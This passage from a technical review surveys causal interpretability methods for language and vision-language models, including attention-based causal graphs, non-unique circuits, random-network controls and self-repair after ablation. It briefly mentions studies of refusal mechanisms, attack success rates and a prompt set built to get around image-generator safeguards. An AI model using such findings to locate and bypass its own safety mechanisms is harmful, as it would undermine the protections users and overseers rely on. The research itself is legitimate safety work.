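Token order also narrows down the graph in a model like LLaVA, because later tokens can't influence earlier ones. Only the first of the three graphs in the table remains, though a hidden common cause could still explain either edge. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to models with this ordering in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. They also divided each row of A by its diagonal entry, as in the example above, which changes the covariance but none of the correlations or partial correlations.

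### What has to be true

Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is among those the PAG represents if several assumptions hold:

- **Causal Markov.** Once a token's direct causes are known, the token is independent of everything except its own effects.
- **Causal faithfulness.** Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and none is a coincidence.
- **Linear effects and Gaussian noise.** Without these, a partial correlation of zero need not mean independence.
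- **Training data from causal models.** A causal graph generated each training sequence, and the graph may differ from one sequence to the next.
- **Outputs that identify tokens.** Each token's output in the last attention layer corresponds to that token and no other.

The last condition suits BERT, which learns to predict a hidden word from the output at that word's position. It suits LLaVA much less well, because LLaVA is trained to predict the next text token and never an image token.

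Researchers also disagree about whether attention captures causal structure. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, argue that attention tends to learn spurious correlations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, transformers trained to forecast reveal the causes of what they predict. But the proof relies on how strongly the forecast responds to each past input, which researchers measure with gradients, not attention weights.

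The best evidence for the attention approach comes from board games, where the rules are known. Rohekar and colleagues gave 1,000 sequences of random legal moves to a small model trained on about 132,000 real Othello games. They scored how clearly the independence tests separated related from unrelated moves in each attention head. The model was more likely to produce a legal move when this score was high. The full set of tests distinguished legal from illegal predictions for sequences of 15 to 22 moves, while pairwise correlations alone did so at only one sequence length.

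They also found that switching off attention heads with low scores did less damage to legal play than switching off those with high scores. This intervention suggests that heads with a clear structure matter more, but it doesn't test whether any particular arrow in the graph is right. They write that the method "supports only rung-1 inference", meaning association, and that causal conclusions depend on the added assumptions.

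### From a graph to an explanation

To explain a prediction, Rohekar and colleagues use the graph to search for a small set of tokens whose removal changes the prediction. They call the procedure CLEANN:

1. Add the model's prediction to the input, run the model again and read the attention matrix of the last layer.
2. Infer the PAG and find the tokens that could be connected to the prediction.
3. Form candidate sets, starting with single tokens close to the prediction in the graph.
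4. Remove each set from the original input and rerun the model.
5. Stop at the first set whose removal changes the prediction, or try larger sets further away.

Steps 1 to 3 use only association, but step 4 intervenes on the input, so any set that CLEANN returns has passed a causal test even if the graph is wrong. CLEANN uses the graph only to choose which sets to try first, so a good graph should lead to smaller sets.

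Rohekar and colleagues tested this with a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For reviews of 60 tokens, CLEANN's sets had 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that use raw attention. In one negative review, all three methods picked the word "bad". CLEANN added "but", while the others added "pizza" or "cinema". With a film recommender, CLEANN's sets were smaller than those of the simpler attention method in about 25% of cases and larger in 10%.

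Some of CLEANN's advantage may come from its search. It tries small sets of words before large ones, while the two competing methods build up a set by hill climbing, which can leave unnecessary words in it. Running CLEANN's search with a random graph would show how much the inferred graph contributes.

### The yellow shirt

LVLM-Interpret applies CLEANN to LLaVA. In the main example, a user asks what colour a man's shirt is in a photograph, and LLaVA answers that it is yellow. The tool uses the 50 image tokens with the highest attention values for "yellow" as nodes. It infers a PAG from the last layer's attention and builds a tree with "yellow" at the root. The published figure uses head 24 and marks the image tokens at each of several distances from "yellow". Users can change the distance to see a smaller or larger set of tokens.

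The tool also offers two attribution methods, which make no claim about causal structure:

| Method | What it measures | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | How much weight one token gives another | One layer and head at a time |
| Relevancy map | How relevant each input token is to an output word, with scores passed backwards from the output | Language model and vision encoder |
| Causal graph | Which tokens remain related after accounting for other tokens | Last layer of the language model |

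The causal graph improves on raw attention by taking other tokens into account, but it concentrates on the last layer and covers much less of the model than the relevancy map. In SSU-Bench, image information had usually passed into the text by the middle of the network, and the final token hardly needed direct access to the image. If colour information follows the same route, the image tokens that determined the answer could have low attention in the last layer and be left out of the graph's 50 nodes.

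If the tool follows CLEANN's first step literally, it feeds "yellow" back into LLaVA before reading the attention. LLaVA would then compute the attention weights at that word's position after choosing the word, so those weights could not have caused the choice.

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues write that masking the explaining tokens would make the model give a different answer. That was the stopping rule in the earlier text and film experiments, but they report no such test on LLaVA, so the yellow-shirt graph is an illustration. To validate it, they could mask the selected tokens and compare the effect with masking the same number of random shirt tokens, or the same number of tokens with the highest attention. They could repeat this for other heads, since each of the 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B's last layer would give its own graph.

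LVLM-Interpret includes a case study that intervenes on LLaVA's inputs, but it analyses the results with relevancy maps. Recolouring a shirt purple or green changed LLaVA's answer to match. For an unchanged picture of a garbage truck, LLaVA said the door was open or closed depending on the wording of the question. Relevancy scores were higher for the image than for the text in the shirt example, and higher for the text in the truck example, which fits both results. The recolouring shows that the answer depends on the shirt's colour, but not that the tokens in the causal graph transmit the colour information.

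The case study contains no harmful requests or refusals because it uses MMVP, a benchmark of simple visual questions that VLMs often get wrong. For safety work, the method could suggest which parts of an image led to a harmful answer, but finding the internal channel would still require ablation or patching.

### Why deterministic networks strain faithfulness

Causal faithfulness is a reasonable assumption for many systems with plenty of independent noise. A neural network with fixed weights adds no noise of its own, because the input determines every internal state.

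*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a simple example in which the PC algorithm misses a direct cause. X causes Y and Y causes Z, but Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y can't vary, so Y and Z appear independent given X. X and Z are also independent given Y, because Y carries all of X's effect. The algorithm therefore removes both the Y–Z and X–Z edges, which leaves Z unconnected. In a linear model, the partial correlation is undefined, because ρ(X,Y) is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

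Rohekar and colleagues avoid exact determinism by treating the value vectors as noise, but near-determinism can still cause problems. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes near-determinism as likely among measurements at neighbouring grid points, such as those in weather data, because they are almost interchangeable. Neighbouring image patches are likely to be similar in the same way.

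Attention can also produce near-determinism. Suppose two tokens each give 99% of their attention to the first input token and 1% to themselves. According to AAᵀ, their outputs have a correlation of 0.9999. Holding the first token constant removes this correlation completely, because only the separate 1% contributions remain. Whether the graph has an edge between the two tokens therefore depends on a tiny part of their outputs, so small errors in the assumed covariance could easily change the result.

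Faithfulness can also fail when effects cancel out. In a three-variable model from *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), X₁ affects X₃ directly with weight a₁₃ and also through X₂ with weights a₁₂ and a₂₃. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. If a₁₃ is −1 and the other two weights are 1, the covariance is zero, and a simple correlation test shows no relation between X₁ and X₃ even though X₁ affects X₃. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation can make an effect too small to detect. The counterweight heads in GPT-2 are somewhat similar, because they reduce support for a name that other heads promote.

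*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses "exclusive or" relations, in which an outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. If both conditions are as random as coin flips, neither alone predicts the outcome, so an algorithm that relies on pairwise tests removes both edges. Hazards that depend on an image and a text together are rarely this extreme, but a lack of pairwise correlation still can't rule out a joint cause.

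### Influential image tokens outside the object

The tokens marked in the yellow-shirt example look plausible if they fall on the shirt. In *Where To Look?* (August 2026), Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh tested whether influential image tokens generally lie on the object in question. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They added noise to an image, restored one clean state at a time in the vision encoder, and measured how much of the lost score came back. They compared this recovery, Γ, with how much each token's patch overlapped a box around the target.

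Across 100 samples, the correlation between recovery and overlap was only 0.062, and it stayed low at every layer. In six larger VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and a Qwen model, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09 under two kinds of image corruption.

The overlap measure makes individual cases hard to interpret. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover together, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of the main examples of a mismatch is a token with a recovery of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but a token in the middle of the target could have the same overlap. If the correlation is calculated across images, differences in box size could also weaken it. Several other highly ranked tokens are better evidence of a mismatch because their patches did not touch the box at all.

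One explanation is the vision encoder's own attention, which mixes information from across the image, so by the later layers a token can carry information from far outside its patch. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from CLIP and found that the patch where a feature is most active often isn't the one that causes the activity. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose. When they tested this by inserting patches into an image, the patches chosen by their causal method restored or suppressed the feature better than those where it was most active.

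Patching on SSU-Bench showed a much closer link with location, but its two images differ only in the edited region, so the relevant information must start there. Kumar S and colleagues degraded the image and tested which states help recover a match, and background or context can also help. In either case, a marked token's position on the shirt is weak evidence that its information came from the shirt.

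### Graph learning on sparse features

Graph-learning algorithms can also run on internal features, which would bring them closer to a search for unsafe channels. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this for text-to-image models in *Beyond the Black Box*. They trained sparse autoencoders at three stages of image generation, recorded which features were active, and used the PC algorithm to connect features across stages. One graph links a feature for a cat's whole face to features for its eyes and mouth. Steering the face feature changed the entire face, while steering the eye feature changed little besides the eyes.

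Kong and colleagues also used the features to prevent nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On P4D, a set of prompts designed to get around safeguards, the share of images that a detector flagged fell from 98.7% to 0.66%. Other methods had lower, and so better, scores on two of the four benchmarks, although Kong and colleagues say they achieved the best results on all of them.

Steering a feature tests a node, not an arrow. Testing an arrow would require changing one feature and checking whether the linked feature responds more than an unlinked one. The direction of the arrows also depends on the theory that parts such as wheels and a frame cause the concept of a bicycle. The image generator works in the opposite order, from the overall shape to the details, so the arrows don't necessarily follow the network's computation.

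In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) inferred graphs over 64 sparse features in GPT-2 Medium, a text-only model. Their "Causal Fidelity Score" compares the effect of removing well-connected features with the effect of removing random ones. It averaged 5.65 for their method and 1.03 for a random choice. They calculated these effects by setting features to zero in the fitted linear equations, without rerunning GPT-2, so the score measures properties of the fitted graph and can't show that the graph describes the model correctly. All 64 features also come from layer 12, and the network has no step in which one of them could cause another.

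*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by predicting later features from earlier ones and pointing every arrow in the order of computation. The paper compares its method with existing ones on 16 synthetic cases and on the name-completion task involving Mary and John. The order of computation determines the arrows' direction, but an earlier state the researchers left out could still influence both features that an arrow connects.

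None of these three studies examines a VLM that answers questions about images. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does, but it intervenes on the model instead of learning a graph. The researchers trained probes on VLMs that were answering questions about diagrams, then replaced the states where the probes worked well with those states' average over the dataset. This reduced accuracy on node colour, node shape and edge colour in all four models. To check an inferred graph of a VLM's features in a similar way, researchers would need to change the feature at each arrow's tail and measure the feature at its head.

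## Small networks with more than one valid explanation

CARE, SSU-Bench and the neuron searches each identify a location inside a model. Even if every intervention worked as intended, another location might have passed the same tests. A VLM has far too many alternatives to rule this out by testing them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to make testing every alternative possible.

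Their main example is a network that learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output and 18 connections. It computes XOR perfectly, so the only open question is how it does so.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

An explanation here consists of an algorithm, such as a combination of AND and OR gates, and a place in the network for each step. Researchers can start with either part.

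The circuit-first strategy starts by looking for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and kept it only if it gave the same answer as the full network on every input. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit. An assignment passed if it was consistent, meaning that the 0 or 1 they read from each neuron always matched what its gate would compute from the values read from its input neurons.

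The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), uses activation patching. Researchers patch the chosen neurons, make the same swap in the formula's intermediate value, and check whether the network and the formula give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output after the same intermediate value is swapped in both. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs for each intermediate value. A placement passed only if the outputs matched for every pair.

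The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits. They had an average of about 536 valid gate assignments each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas, and both passed, in a total of 159 placements.

### One neuron, two gates

A second network of the same size shows where some of these explanations come from. It has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 gate assignments, and the paper lists all 24 assignments for one of the circuits. In that circuit, the first neuron's activation falls into three ranges, but a gate has only two values, so the ranges can be divided at either of two points.

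| Inputs | Activation of the first neuron | Cut at −0.003 | Cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | between the cuts | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron computes "not both" with the lower cut and "neither" with the upper cut, and the second neuron allows the same two readings. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. So in one explanation the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in another they swap roles. Both explanations fit every activation on every input.

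An intervention can distinguish between them. For example, we can run the network on (0, 1), which gives an output of 1, and replace the first neuron's state with its state from (1, 1). If that neuron computes "not both", its value drops to 0 and the output should become 0. If it computes "neither", its value is 0 for both inputs and the output should stay at 1. Twelve of the 24 assignments make the first prediction and twelve the second, so this patch would rule out at least half of them. The totals are therefore so large partly because the consistency test includes no such patch.

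The algorithm-first search does include such interventions, and it settled this question. In every placement that passed, the second neuron computes "not both" or its opposite. But the search didn't find a unique explanation. Of 56 possible XOR formulas, four passed, in 12 placements. These placements form six pairs, and the two in each pair differ only in which of a neuron's two states counts as 1, so six is a fairer total. The six still differ in which neurons take part and whether the second hidden layer already holds the finished answer.

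As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first placement. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the totals, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

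### Explanations of untrained networks

A method can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights:

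| Method | Result on random networks |
|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Can still look plausible |
| Probes | Can read information with high accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Find features that seem interpretable |
| Circuit search | Finds several incompatible explanations |
| Causal abstraction (algorithm first) | Can match an algorithm that the network doesn't carry out |

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders got similar automatic interpretability scores on trained and randomised models. The circuit result from Méloux and colleagues is less damaging than it looks, because their untrained networks happened to compute a logic gate, so there was a real computation to explain.

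The causal abstraction result is more serious because the method relies on interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied causal abstraction to Pythia, a family of text-only models, on name-completion sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researchers trained an "alignment map" that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates, swapped some of those coordinates between two runs and converted the result back. With a flexible, non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map is itself a trained network, so it can supply computation that the model lacks.

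Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, so restricting the maps to linear ones seems to help. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the restriction some support, noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that still found spurious pathways, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

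Plain ablation and patching don't train a map, so CARE's blocking and SSU-Bench's patching can't produce this particular artefact.

### Testing a finding against alternatives

The proposed remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to repeat the whole analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. If B is the number of such networks and k of them give a result at least as strong as the real one, then

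p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks and k = 0, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, using 100 copies with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The other layers can fail the test and still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

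Running an untrained copy of Qwen on the same samples would be a useful check on CARE's clustering measures, because it would show how much of the separation at layer 13 comes from the inputs themselves. It wouldn't help with the blocking experiments, because an untrained model writes gibberish and so produces no refusals that blocking could remove.

General damage is still the more relevant alternative explanation for those experiments. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small text-only model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on new questions. Yet giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those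 values barely varied. The model depended on a nearly constant signal with no detectable connection to the particular question.

Whether a finding passes a test depends heavily on what it is compared with. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as comparisons, and counts a finding only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from those networks. Shuffling the labels, a more common control, was useless in that study because every concept passed easily. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) adds that a method that rejects one chosen set of false cases may still accept others.

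A real mechanism can have several valid explanations, and random networks can't solve this problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a network like the toy one, which refuses when at least one channel is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every answer, as does one with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help. If a researcher sets A to 1 on a harmless request, the network refuses, which the B-only circuit can't predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both channels. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper therefore recommends reporting every remaining explanation and how much the result varies across inputs and analysis choices.

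### From toy networks to language models

None of these experiments used a VLM, and some features of the toy networks exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit needs only four right answers to pass, while researchers can test a VLM on thousands of requests. The toy networks also had fewer explanations when they learned several gates, and a VLM performs a vast number of tasks with the same weights. On the other hand, a VLM has far more parts that can be combined into circuits, and its tests are looser, since CARE compares attack success rates while Méloux and colleagues required a perfect match.

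Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in pretrained language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the name task, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. They found two with 100% accuracy. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they share only 96. Across 20 searches, the circuits had 11 connections in common.

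Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism, but the circuits have more in common than their small overlap suggests. The 11 shared connections reached over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. Searches that excluded those three found no good circuit for the whole task, and succeeded only after the researchers split it by the order of the names. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

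Different-looking circuits may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits differed, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect real differences in small networks that the team had trained to use two separate rules.

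Valid explanations can disagree about where a behaviour is located, which anyone repairing the network needs to know. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeated the search for GPT-2's name circuit with thousands of combinations of published settings. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a result, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6% in late ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two combinations still placed the behaviour in different parts of the network 27% of the time. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the searches did better than chance but did not give a dependable location. The circuits also showed almost no functional agreement, unlike those of Makou and colleagues, possibly because Mahale varied the method while Makou and colleagues varied the inputs.

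The result also depends on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward modules were consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent. A layer range like CARE's may therefore be easier to reproduce than a list of neurons, but less likely to be specific to safety.

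Alternative explanations may also be more common when a model is unsure. In another experiment, Yavuz copied the states of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a harder question whose answer was Scar, and the model then answered Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the neurons for this and similar questions in three small models. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. The 17 included 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If it extends to safety behavior, refusals of borderline requests would be the least likely to depend on a single channel.

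### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts and controls behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and cite a dispute over a patching method. Critics said the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misdescribe how a model works. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predicted and controlled the model. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

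*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours judging explanations by their use, but holds that claims of usefulness need the same comparisons and margins of error as any other claim. Joshi and colleagues warn that pragmatism "without discipline can become an excuse for vagueness", because researchers can report success on easy tests without asking whether that success generalises. Uniqueness matters even more to someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm, since finding it requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

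The pragmatic reply is good enough for much safety work. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can judge an edit by the attack success rate and how well the model still handles ordinary requests. CARE's repair can be worth using even though it works almost as well at other depths in Qwen.

This reply requires giving up the claim that one particular channel is responsible. Blocking layers 12 to 14 has a definite, repeatable effect on the attack success rate. Calling these layers *the* place where safety happens is a stronger claim, because it implies that no other part could do the same job. Suppose a model can produce harmful answers through either of two channels, and every attack in the test set uses the first. Removing that channel brings the attack success rate to zero. The explanation "the first channel is responsible" is then enough to predict and control every result in the test,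 but it fails for any attack that uses the second channel.

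## The assumptions each case needs

Measured effects alone can't establish that one channel is responsible for unsafe answers, so the claim also requires assumptions. Researchers who study neural networks need fewer assumptions than researchers who study patients.

### What full access makes unnecessary

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe causal research on neural networks as almost the opposite of causal research elsewhere. Researchers know the causal model down to each parameter, can intervene as often as they like, and can read every variable at once.

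Suppose the doctor in Pearl's aspirin example wants to use patients' records to find out whether aspirin affects recovery. Of 100 severe patients, 80 take aspirin, and of 100 mild patients, 20 do. Aspirin has no effect, and 40% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients recover whether or not they take it. Then 48 of the 100 aspirin takers recover, compared with 72 of the 100 others, so aspirin looks harmful. Giving out the headache-causing drug at random wouldn't help, because patients would still choose whether to take aspirin.

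Mediation analysis of recorded data must assume no hidden confounding, meaning that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) gives the version of this assumption that economists use for treatments. Among people who are alike on the measured factors, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how each person would fare with or without it.

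A researcher who edits a network can drop this assumption because they set the mediator themselves. Fu and colleagues blocked the same layers on every request, regardless of how dangerous the request was. Once the researcher has fixed the edit, the inputs and the score, the average effect is the difference between two measured averages. Some sampling error remains if the inputs represent a larger set.

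That effect is narrow, since it concerns one edit, one set of inputs and one score. To conclude that the edited part normally carries refusals, or that attacks work through it, researchers also have to assume that:

- the edited state resembles states that the model produces normally;
- no other part compensates for the edit;
- the edited units match the variables named in the claim;
- the score measures harm;
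- the effect carries over to new inputs.

### States that the model never produces

Suppose a model's normal states, plotted by two of their numbers, fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside a region of almost any shape. It also reports that three common methods, tested on language models, all moved the states away from their usual distribution.

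An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from normal ones only in directions that don't affect later layers. Otherwise it can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Their example is a network that outputs class A when the sum of its three hidden units is above zero. The researcher adds the average difference between A states and B states to each B state.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
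|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit changes the class both times, but on the first kind of B input, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. We therefore learn nothing from that result about how the network normally recognises class A.

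Blocking whole layers, as CARE does, creates unnatural states of a different kind, and work on text-only models gives a reason to worry about them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the layer before it had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring additions averaged about −0.2, and the pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

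In some directions, the next layer cancels nearly everything the previous layer wrote, while in others it reinforces what was written. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

If the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B works similarly, blocking layers 12 to 14 also removes layer 12's corrections to layer 11. Material that the model would normally delete then stays in the residual stream, which could cause some of the extra harmful answers. Blocking other layers removes corrections too, so the peak in the middle of the model still needs an explanation, though the explanation need not be that the middle layers specialise in refusal.

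SSU-Bench is less exposed to this problem because each patched vector comes from a normal run on a closely matched input. Only the combination is unnatural, as when a final token from the safe run follows text from the unsafe one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often such interventions succeed through an abnormal mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four text-only language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so disabling them showed which successful interventions depended on them.

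In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", successes that used a planted pathway were usually closer to the model's normal states than genuine successes were, possibly because a small push was enough to trigger the pathway. Two common distance measures therefore detected the suspicious successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46.

Liu and Chen's own test covers later layers instead. It reruns the intervention while holding each later FFN neuron within its range on normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test identified the planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

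They then ran the test on unmodified models, including the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. No successful whole-state patch depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is encouraging for SSU-Bench, which relies on whole-state patches, although the tasks involved grammar, pronouns and names rather than safety. The test would also have missed almost all unusual combinations, since it caught at most 2.6% of those the researchers had planted.

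### Parts that take over

In the toy network that refuses when at least one of two channels is 1, ablating either channel alone changes nothing. Language models show a more active form of this redundancy, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. They ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual statements.

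For each layer, they compared two quantities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input they may depend on.

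Later layers compensated in two ways. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late FFNs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches parts off during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

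*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and it sometimes overshot. Possibly 30% of it came from a normalization step rather than from changes in other heads or FFNs. In this step, the model divides the final vector by its overall size before computing word scores. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves the contributions of the remaining components slightly larger.

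Even a small change in scale can distort the measured effect of removing a head. Suppose the correct word scores 15 and one head contributes 0.5 of that. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the change in scale raises this by 2%, the score is 14.79 and the measured loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Setting a head's output to zero, which resembles what CARE does to whole layers, can change the scale a lot.

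Compensation makes a part look less important than it is, so it weakens null results more than positive ones. CARE found a large effect from bypassing the FFNs even though other parts could compensate. Its small effect from uniform attention is harder to interpret, because attention may contribute more than the result shows if later layers compensated. The same caution applies to the search by Li, Zhang and colleagues, which found almost no neurons behind the refusal of harmful images.

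Patrawala and colleagues also saw compensation between neighbouring layers. When they subtracted a layer's entire contribution, the next layer often pushed in the missing direction. They note that this may be a separate mechanism from the normal corrections.

### A direction that works without being used

Some researchers patch one direction within a state instead of the whole state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the result can be misleading even when the patch works perfectly.

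Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and h₃ carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output, while the second is connected but always 0.

When the network runs on x = 1, its hidden state is (1, 0, 1). A researcher then patches in the state for x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0). This sets h₁ + h₂ to 5, its value for x = 5, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1. So h₁ becomes 3, h₂ becomes 2, and h₃ stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The patch has this effect because h₁ carries information about the input and h₂ connects to the output, although the network never uses the two units together.

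Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the name-completion task with Mary and John. They tested patches in an FFN that earlier work had found unimportant, and measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average after the patch.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
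| Whole FFN activation | −8% |
| Trained direction in the FFN | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% |

A direction inside the FFN had a large effect, although replacing the whole FFN activation did not produce the intended change. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence of its own eliminated most of that effect. The residual-stream direction passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues think such dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could overwrite facts in layers where tracing did not find them.

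In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine direction can overlap with directions that have no effect through the next weights, because a network's normal activity can also vary along those directions. Their counterexample is h₃ in the small network. Patching along only the part of h₃ that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction that everyone accepts seems to fail the check.

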